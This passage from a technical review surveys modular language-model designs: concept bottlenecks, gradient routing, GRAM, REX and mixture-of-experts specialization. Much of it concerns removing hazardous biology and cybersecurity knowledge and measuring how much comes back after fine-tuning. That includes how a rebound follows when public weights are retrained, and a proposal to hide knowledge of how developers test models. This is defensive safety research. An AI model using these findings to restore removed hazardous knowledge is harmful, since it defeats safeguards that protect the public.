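About a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the training, during which nobody had injected a concept. In the next stage, it added four short practice phases in which the model learned to activate an injected concept and use words that express it. In a comparison of two shorter runs, one with these phases and one without, the practice mainly improved quality, from 0.99 to 1.14, and left benchmark scores about the same. This matters for any editable design because a model can have a vector for every concept and still respond badly when someone uses one. Even with practice, steering only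 matched the earlier model's prompting score.

None of these tests measures how steering affects unrelated abilities, but suppressing a concept has a visible side effect. Subtracting the vector for academic and commercial publishing made words such as "Publisher" and "ISBN" less likely, as intended. It also made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because their output vectors point partly in the opposite direction. Guide Labs avoids this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely.

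Giving each concept its own vector doesn't remove superposition, although Guide Labs says its design avoids the problem. To save memory, its model builds all of its roughly 100,000 unnamed concept vectors from only 256 directions. Even if these vectors pointed in random directions within that space, two of them would have a typical cosine of about 0.06, so changing one would slightly affect many others.

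The named concepts are also too broad for editing facts. They include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", and most labels apply to passages of roughly 150 tokens or more. An editor could use these concepts to make the model write more about travel, but not to make it say that the Space Needle is in Paris.

It is unclear how much the module reduces quality at this size. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B, but the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. To isolate the module's effect, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it, and describes the reduction in quality as a small, fixed offset. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of those models and has no counterpart without the module. The fitted curves also predict that very large autoregressive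 models would have a lower loss with the module than without it (1.19 against 1.86). Guide Labs suspects that the module, which makes up most of the smallest models, worsened their performance and made the curve look too steep. If so, the curves can't show how much the module affects quality at larger sizes.

### Information that bypasses the concepts

Because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, adding the three parts to get h̄ always gives h, the transformer's original output. In normal use, the concepts therefore describe the prediction but don't limit it. Suppose a word's score from h is 10, with 3 points from named concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 2 from the residual. If the model had detected the named concepts less strongly, so that they supplied only 1 point, the residual would supply 4 and the prediction would be the same.

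Training randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model can't rely on it completely. By Guide Labs' measure, the concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to each prediction, but that figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If named concepts supplied 10% of the total, unnamed ones 80% and the residual 10%, the measure would be 90%, but someone who controlled every named concept would control only 10% of the total. Guide Labs tried removing the residual from a smaller model, which would force everything through the concepts, but decided to keep it because the loss of capability was too large.

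A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that training activations to match human labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labeled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The steering results show that the concept vectors can affect what the model writes, but not that the model depends on a concept when nobody is steering. A direct test would be to hold ε fixed, switch off the active concepts one at a time, and check whether the answers change as each concept's name suggests.

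A named concept's activation can also carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call concept leakage. A "sports" activation might vary slightly with the gender of the person in the text, and later parts of the model could learn to use that variation. Guide Labs reduces this risk by often replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training. It phases this out before training ends because no labels are available when people use the model. Training can then favor encoding extra information in the concepts again.

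Backpack models have no residual channel, but Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that these models could bypass the meanings of their senses in another way. If a text supplies enough different sense vectors, a powerful enough weighting network could combine them to produce almost any output, whatever the individual senses mean. The weighting network is an ordinary transformer and is as hard to edit as any other.

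### Whether a fixed list of concepts can keep up

Only the concept bottlenecks need a list of concept names. Guide Labs made its list by having language models tag millions of documents and then merging the tags. When it showed people the characteristic words of 100 concepts, they recognized a concept in 55% of their ratings and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%, so part of the list is doubtful even for today's text.

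Guide Labs' measurements improve with more computation. Larger models detect the labeled concepts more accurately, and their concept vectors point more clearly to words that match the concepts' names. Steerling-8B's vectors were rated 3.77 for this match on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the 3.87 predicted from the smaller models. These results are encouraging for the concepts already on the list, but they measure editability only indirectly and can't show which concepts are missing.

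The unnamed concepts are meant to cover what the named ones miss. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of new ones, including British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" across six languages. Having them makes it less important to get the list of named concepts right in advance, but someone still has to find and label the unnamed ones after training, much as with a sparse autoencoder.

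With a fixed list, the module also takes up a smaller share of a larger model. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and 4% of Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs expects it to make up less than 1% of a frontier model. That estimate assumes that the frontier model needs no more concepts than the small one. If a more capable model needs a longer list, both the module and the work of labeling will grow.

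A list of named concepts may not cover everything a model learns. Oskin suggests that many "A and not B" units detect combinations that help with prediction but match no human category. Editors could still change such a unit, perhaps with few side effects, but they would have to run experiments to learn what it does.

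## Sending labeled data to removable modules during training

Labels can train named concepts, as in a concept bottleneck, but they can also control which part of a network learns from which data. If text labeled as biology could change only one set of weights, called a module, then deleting that module would remove most of what the model had learned from that text. Nobody would have to search the network for that knowledge, and the remaining weights would have had little chance to develop a backup for it.

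Data filtering, the obvious alternative, leaves the biology text out of training. Researchers treat it as the standard for removal, but each filtered run produces one fixed model, and that model still learns from any unlabeled biology text.

### Blocking gradients

After each batch of text, training uses gradients to decide how to change each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these gradients depending on what the text is about. At a chosen layer, they replace the activation a by

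m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum equals a whatever m is, so the prediction stays the same. With m = 1, the text trains the weights that produced a as usual. With m = 0, no gradient reaches those weights through a.

In one test, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and let only one dimension of the residual stream learn to predict the word "California" in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words with output vectors closest to that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed none of these words. Adding a single number to that dimension steered the model toward writing about California.

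Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge from a model by adding new neurons to some layers, training from scratch while routing labeled text to those neurons, and deleting them at the end. A few more training steps repair the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, targeting stories that mention forests or trees. When every such story was labeled, filtering them out of the training data gave the most lasting removal. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But performance on other stories fell as they routed more data.

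The method worked less cleanly in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, where the researchers routed only 20 biology words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on specialized biology text (by 1.69). After a short round of training on general text to repair the damage, and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on general text.

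Routing can separate behaviors as well as topics. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with two sub-networks to move around a small grid containing wanted and unwanted goal squares. In some episodes the trainer could see which kind of goal square the agent had reached, and those episodes trained only the matching sub-network. When the trainer could check 5% of squares, the sub-network for the wanted goal did about as well as other methods with six times as much oversight.

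### How a module absorbs unlabeled text

When some labels are missing, routing works better than filtering because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labeled biology text first trains the module to develop features that help predict biology. These features also respond to unlabeled biology text, so the model already predicts that text fairly well. This leaves less error, so the other weights learn less from the unlabeled text.

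For this to happen, the module has to take part in predicting unlabeled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each kind of data its own expert and runs only one expert at a time. When Cloud and colleagues tested it on the forest stories, the general expert learned from the unlabeled ones, and deleting the forest expert removed nothing unless every story had a label. The module also has to be large enough to hold the knowledge. Otherwise the model has to store some of it elsewhere, as the online post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out.

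### Masking weights instead of activations

Blocking the gradient at a feed-forward neuron's activation stops the neuron's key (its pattern detector) from learning, but not its value (what it adds to the output). The value's gradient is the activation multiplied by the gradient at the layer's output, and neither depends on the gradient at the activation. Blocking also cuts off part of the gradient to earlier layers, which distorts the updates that should still happen.

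Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute every gradient normally and then set the gradients of all weights outside the module to zero. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target topic | Whole network | Module only |
| Labeled as another topic | Network with the module set to zero | Everything outside the module |
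| Unlabeled | Whole network | Whole network |

Practicing on other topics with the module at zero prepares the network for losing it.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in every layer. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabeled, deleting the module removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, and better than a filter that missed the same 1%. But the resulting model was weaker at English, about as good as the model trained with the imperfect filter was after 80% of its training.

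Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled Spanish had reached the rest of the network by finding how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match the network's performance after deletion. In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 out of 144 million, or 0.7%. A filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 100% by definition.

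Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it was between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish data was unlabeled. Each layer's module kept the same number of neurons and attention heads, so the module made up a smaller share of the larger networks, which makes the trend more encouraging. But the training data also grew with model size, and all the models were very small.

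Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly, by measuring how strongly text without masking would change each part of the network. Spanish changed the module much more than English did. Both languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts, so the size of the updates alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the target. Shilov and colleagues compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed articles that Wikipedia's classifier labeled as biology, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

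Each loss is expressed as a compute penalty, the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still match that loss. On biology, masking had a penalty of 99%, compared with 95% and 96% for the filters. On the neighboring subjects, its penalty was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Masking therefore kept part of the medicine and chemistry that strict filtering discards.

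Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures), while the filtered models learned general subjects 10% to 15% better than the ordinary model because they spent the training time that filtering freed on other articles.

The removal was hard to undo. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 92 million biology tokens after masking, 92 million after strict filtering and 85 million after weak filtering. It took only 13 million after RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of an unwanted topic. The whole dataset has about 137 million biology tokens, so the masked model needed about two-thirds of that amount. Some of this resistance came from the masked model being slightly weaker. When compared with filtered models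 that had equally good general knowledge, it relearned biology about as fast as the weakly filtered one.

The masked model already had an 85% penalty on biology before the module was deleted. Only the small module could learn from the labeled articles, and it apparently couldn't learn much. Such poor performance is acceptable if the module will be removed permanently, but not if trusted users need to turn it back on. In another version, the module was larger and biology text could also change the word embeddings and the feed-forward output weights. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after, so it performed better than the first version with the module on but also retained more biology once the module was deleted.

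### A switch for each topic

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, aims to give one model several working switches. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a group of extra neurons for each topic to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is

core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if that topic is on and 0 if it is off.

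On text about a labeled topic, the core and that topic's module make predictions together. The module learns from every batch of this text, but the core learns from only some (half in the main experiment). On general text, the core learns from every batch, and in some batches one randomly chosen module is active and learns too. This random activation trains the core to work with or without modules.

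Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = step at which an ordinary model reached this loss / step at which it reached its final loss

The ordinary model has the same general design and trains on all the text. Suppose it trains for 10,000 steps and ends with a biology loss of 2.50. With its biology module off, GRAM has a loss of 2.63, which the ordinary model reached at step 6,000. The compute ratio is then 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so this ratio does not mean that GRAM has lost 40% of its biology knowledge. In this example, the last 40% of training lowered the loss by only about 5%.

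Too little or too much random activation lowered one of the compute ratios. In a 26-million-parameter model trained without it, the compute ratio on general text was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When a random module was active on every general batch, the core came to depend on having one active, and the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79. At intermediate settings, both ratios were about 0.93.

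A second setting controls how often the core learns from topic text, and it trades isolation against quality. When the core never learned from topic text, the ratio was 0.88 for topics switched on and 0.69 for topics switched off. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

### Stories and specialist text

The 26-million-parameter model learned from children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared it with filtered models, with LoRA and with MaxEnt, an after-the-fact method that trains a finished model to be uncertain about the unwanted topic. LoRA here means training an ordinary model on the filtered text, freezing it, and then training a small add-on for each topic. These are the compute ratios:

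| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even filtering leaves a ratio of 0.78, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from other children's stories. Turning off the alien module still changed what GRAM wrote. Given a story that opens with a strange whirring noise, GRAM continued with a small alien when the module was on and with tiny robots when it was off.

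Increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 hardly affected the topics that were switched on. Removal became somewhat weaker, as the ratios for removed topics rose but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. The total amount of topic text stayed the same, so each module had less to learn from.

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each topic had about 40 million tokens and a module a tenth as wide as the core. GRAM nearly matched data filtering on general text, on the topics kept and on the topics removed, and it needed only one training run, while filtering needed five.

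GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt. But the retraining attack was mild, using about half a million tokens per topic, or 1.3% of the topic's training text. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to produce partial recovery, even in filtered models.

A module can also be partly on. As the researchers raised a module's strength from 0 to 1, performance on its topic rose steadily to about the level of the ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed flat.

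### Where GRAM did better than LoRA

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on routing gradients from the start of training. The test suited LoRA, though, because each topic had little text and the model saw that text only once. The form of the add-on also made little difference, since extra neurons and LoRA's low-rank matrices gave similar results in a 100-million-parameter comparison when trained the same way.

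Turning four modules on or off independently gives 16 versions of one model, but the methods differed when several modules were on together. With all four GRAM modules on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, whereas turning on all four LoRA add-ons lowered performance in every category. GRAM worked with all its modules on even though it had never trained that way, and Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation.

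GRAM also did much better than filtering and LoRA in a test on 400-million-parameter models with half the labels missing. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general text, while GRAM kept every module active on it and updated the whole network. The compute ratio on removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both other methods, though GRAM was slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). This result required much smaller modules, about 1% of the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer.

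The missing labels may have been easier to handle than they would be in practice, because the labeled and unlabeled halves came from the same mixture. The module had therefore been trained on plenty of text like the unlabeled text it needed to absorb. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may not activate the module as strongly. Roland and colleagues list label errors of this kind as an open question.

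### What happens as models grow

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. General training text grew from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and topic text stayed at 1% of that amount. They report results for the version that keeps virology and removes the other three topics. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed topics fell, while general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's.

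A falling ratio means that removal leaves larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size, but a large model may still perform better on the removed topic than a small one. For example, an ordinary small model might have a loss of 4.0 on a topic, rising to 4.1 when the topic is removed, while an ordinary large model has a loss of 3.0, rising to 3.4. Removal raises the large model's loss more, but 3.4 is still lower than the small model's loss before removal. Roland and colleagues confirm that the larger models were still better at the removed topics. For someone worried about misuse, this absolute performance matters more than the ratio.

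The researchers suggest that small models improve on a topic mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models gain more from the specialist text itself, so they lose more without it. The same trend appeared with filtering and LoRA, so it isn't a special strength of GRAM. The experiment does show that GRAM kept up with filtering over a hundredfold range of model sizes.

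Larger models also recovered less of a removed topic when the researchers retrained them on it, but the retraining used half a million tokens at every model size. That is about a fifth of the training text on one topic for the 50-million-parameter model and about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. An attacker trying to restore a larger model's knowledge would presumably use more.

The score for the kept topic jumped at 5 billion parameters because the training setup changed. In the smaller runs, gradients from general text leaked into the modules' updates, and the researchers compensated by showing the model topic text three or four times as often. At 5 billion, they fixed the leak but kept the extra topic text. In a check at 200 million parameters, the same fix raised the ratio for kept topics from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio for removed topics at about 0.7, so the leak probably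 doesn't affect the removal trend. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

### Moving knowledge after training

GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, which aims to move knowledge into removable parts of a finished mixture-of-experts model. REX finds the experts in each layer that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, copies eight of them, and weakens the originals. Training then continues, with hazardous text updating only the copies and general text updating only the original experts while the copies are blocked. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep other text away from them.

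Deleting the copies removes only part of the knowledge, so Jin and colleagues follow the deletion with a light round of RMU. The table shows Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU on the original model | 41.6% | 81.8% |
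| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

The most impressive result is in the last row, where adding back the experts restores nearly all the lost performance. These experts evidently hold the knowledge, though the original experts and shared layers also hold much of it. Results on Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B were broadly similar, but on Intern-S2 restoring the experts raised the score only to 61.9%, compared with 83.4% originally. In a control on Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed the biology score.

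Jin and colleagues emphasize that the removal survives later training. After training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without life-science material, the REX version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on hazardous biology, while a version treated only with a separately tuned RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the REX model had its removable experts attached during this training, so they could absorb any biology it picked up, and the researchers deleted them afterwards.

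Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. Jin and colleagues tested something closer to that case by fine-tuning the stripped model directly, and its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. That is still better than RMU alone, but it is a large rebound from training on data unrelated to biology. REX therefore protects well against the developer's own later training but less well against anyone else's.

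### Entangled topics and missing knowledge

Some topics overlap too much to separate cleanly. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, 57% to 75% of the total drop in MMLU score came from the ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a skill may necessarily harm others that depend on it, which is also a problem for filtering. They hope only that routing makes the trade-off more favorable.

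A capable model might also work out the knowledge it is missing. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, someone asked whether GRAM stays useful once models can learn continually or rederive knowledge. One reply was that it does, because the user would have to supply a lot of relevant material, which the developer could monitor, and because rederiving knowledge takes extra computation. But monitoring doesn't help once the weights are public. None of these experiments tests how well a strong reasoning model can recover the missing knowledge.

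No company is known to use these methods in a product. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as early research that the company has not applied to any production model and may never apply. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, and they don't know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation. The REX results suggest that instruction tuning can preserve it, at least when the modules stay attached. The loss of general performance may also deter developers. One commenter on the post comparing routing with filtering expects frontier companies to prefer filtering for that reason.

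Switching off a whole module is also too coarse for editing individual facts. None of the studies tests changing a single fact inside a module, or measures whether facts overlap less there than in an ordinary network.

Finally, the developer has to choose the topics before training, or before the extra training that REX needs. The post in favor of routing proposes 16 categories of dangerous knowledge, including persuasion techniques and details of how developers test the model. Sixteen switches would give 65,536 possible versions of one model, but there would be no switch for a new topic that became a concern after release.

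## Modules that form without labels

Researchers have also tried to make networks divide into modules without anyone choosing the topics. Some discourage connections between groups of neurons, and others make related text share the same parts of the network.

### Charging for connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. They divided the neurons into groups X₁ to Xₖ and measured

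n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

where W(X, rest) is the total strength of the links leaving a group and vol(X) adds up the link strengths of all its neurons. Each fraction is the share of a group's wiring that leads out of it. With 12 groups, small image classifiers had an n-cut of about 10.3 before training, so roughly 86% of an average group's wiring led elsewhere. Training usually lowered the figure somewhat.

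To lower the n-cut further, the researchers penalized three eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the graph. These eigenvalues are small when the graph splits easily. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons that recognized tiny images of digits, the penalty increased clustering with little loss of accuracy. But n-cut depends only on the weights, so it doesn't measure whether a group of neurons performs a distinct function.

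Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, places the neurons on a plane and charges for long connections:

loss = prediction loss + λ · (sum of d·|w| over all weights)

Here d is the distance between the two neurons that weight w connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty at distance 1 and 2 at distance 4. The program also occasionally swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, if that lowers the penalty. The swap leaves the network's output unchanged.

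When two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two separate parts. The loss in performance was usually modest. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula rose about tenfold from a very low level.

Modules that look separate can still depend on each other. A network that learned addition modulo 59 formed three clearly visible modules, but removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters who decide each answer together, so deleting one damages sums of every kind.

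Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, got more useful modules by penalizing connections in small networks that move an agent through a grid. The networks formed separate modules for different axes of movement, and the researchers changed the modules' weights to confirm what each one did. Stronger penalties moderately reduced the agents' success. In a task with two keys, both modules kept using the input that identifies the right key, because both needed it. Movement divides naturally by axis, but it is much less clear how writing or reasoning would divide.

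### Wiring penalties in language models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested a similar idea on language models. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four equal groups and rewarded a high value of

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

A random matrix scores about 0.25, and one with no connections between groups scores 1. The researchers applied this reward to feed-forward matrices while fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions.

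The modules in Gemma showed hardly any specialization by type of chemistry question, and the model performed worse than one fine-tuned without the reward. In an image classifier, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. But arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary classifier also specialized in particular classes, so the reward had not caused this specialization. The main benefit was smaller circuits. Those in the ordinary image classifier had 61% more parameters on average.

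The paper's first version was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, but the revised version concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". One likely reason is that a wiring penalty controls which neurons connect but not what they compute. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries every module's output to the next layer, where any module can use it.

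### What experts in ordinary models learn

A mixture-of-experts model has separate parts, called experts, by design. In each layer, a router scores every expert for the current token. The layer runs only the few highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of 128 experts. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) lists GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6 among the leading models that use this design. These models would already be modular if each expert held one subject.

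The router often sorts tokens by surface patterns. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by which experts processed them in a standard model and found groups for prepositions, proper names and definite articles. The words of one biology article therefore go to many different experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that routing matches human subject areas only weakly, and *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues against expecting a match unless the model is explicitly trained for one.

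An expert can also specialize in several unrelated things. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one subject, its features would all fall into one group. Instead, they fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. Features assigned at random would have covered about 16.6 groups, so experts are somewhat coherent but don't have a single theme.

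Lasy and colleagues give two reasons. Unrelated topics seldom occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Features share dimensions in superposition for the same reason. Training also penalizes uneven use of the experts. If a batch contains only a few documents, the router can avoid that penalty only by spreading each document over many experts.

Specialization by domain is easier to see in individual neurons than in whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed on text from domains such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15% to 24%. The neurons specific to one domain were concentrated in some experts but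 not confined to them, and those experts served other domains too. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a single neuron inside an expert often identifies a concept nearly as well as a larger set does, which is less true in dense models. Editing selected neurons within experts may therefore work better than editing whole experts.

### One pool of experts per document

EMO is a model that Wang and colleagues trained so that its experts would form usable groups without subject labels. They assumed that the tokens of a document mostly share a subject and made each document draw on a limited pool of experts. In each layer, training does the following:

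1. The router computes its usual probabilities over all the experts for every token in the document.
2. The program averages these probabilities over the document and puts the *d* experts with the highest averages in the pool.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. Each token uses its highest-scoring experts from the pool.

Suppose a token's probabilities for experts A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each token uses two experts. The token would normally use A and B. If the document's pool contains only A, C and D, their probabilities are rescaled to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the token uses A and C. Pools vary by document, but documents on similar subjects tend to get similar pools.

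This rule conflicts with the usual penalty for uneven use, which is

n · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + …)

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average probability. The value is 1 when all the experts are used equally. A batch with one document spread evenly over 32 of 127 experts gives 127 × 32 × (1/32)², or about 4, so the penalty would push the router to break up the pool. Wang and colleagues instead compute the shares fᵢ over many documents at once. Different pools then balance each other out, and each document can keep to its own. Training was unstable without this change.

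They also choose the pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts up to all of them. In a shorter trial with the size fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all of them, because it had learned to work with pools of exactly that size. With random sizes, it scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

The final model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. It has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert that is always on. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion, and trained a standard model of the same design on the same text. With all experts available, the two scored as follows:

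| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The paper describes this as matching the standard model, but EMO is slightly behind on four of the five.

The difference between EMO and the standard model appears when most experts are removed. For each subject area, such as physics or history, Wang and colleagues ran a few example questions, kept the experts with the highest average probabilities and discarded the rest. With 25% of the experts kept, EMO lost about 1 point and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5% kept, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. A drop of 15 points from 42.4% on MMLU would leave a score of 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

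Applying the pool rule only in the final stage of training also worked to some extent:

| Experts kept | MMLU, pool rule throughout | MMLU, pool rule in the final stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

A developer might therefore be able to make an existing model more modular without retraining it from scratch, though nobody has tried this on a model near the frontier.

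EMO's routing also follows subjects more closely. Its tokens form groups such as health, news reporting and US politics, and tokens from one document usually belong to the same group. The early layers show little of this structure, so any knowledge there would be harder to isolate by subject.

### Keeping some experts and deleting others

A group of experts may work alone and still not be cleanly removable. If two groups each contain all of the model's biology knowledge, either one is enough to answer biology questions, so deleting one leaves that knowledge in the model. Golechha and colleagues tested both properties by running each module alone and then switching off only that module. Wang and colleagues report only the first test for EMO. They suggest that developers could disable experts associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, or restrict access to biomedical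 experts, but leave this to future work.

EMO's training gives some reason to expect that removing the 32 experts that matter most for biology would leave some biology knowledge behind. The average pool contains about 68 experts, so biology articles can also train experts outside those 32. The attention layers and the shared expert learn from every document. Even when Jin and colleagues deliberately moved hazardous biology knowledge into chosen experts, knowledge remained in shared parts.

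Deleting one subject's experts could also damage other subjects. If two subjects each relied on 32 of the 127 experts in each layer, chosen independently, they would share about 8 per layer. Removing only the experts that no other subject uses would avoid this, but would leave more of that subject's knowledge in the model.

*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports this kind of deletion in a normally trained model. The experimenters listed the 128 highest-scoring experts for each domain and removed those that appeared on only one domain's list.

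| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| Mathematics only | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Programming only | 78.7% | 71.7% | 55.7% |
| Science only | 79.3% | 59.1% | 61.1% |

The side effects are small, at about 2 points in either direction, but the deletion also removes little, since the model still solved two-thirds of the competition mathematics problems without its mathematics experts. Ordinary experts are apparently specialized enough that deleting those for one domain harms that domain more than others, but not enough to eliminate the model's ability in it.

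*PreMoE* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek-R1, different domains shared 80% to 86% of their top 128 experts but only 4% to 16% of their top two. Each domain therefore depends on a few experts that are largely its own and many more that it shares.

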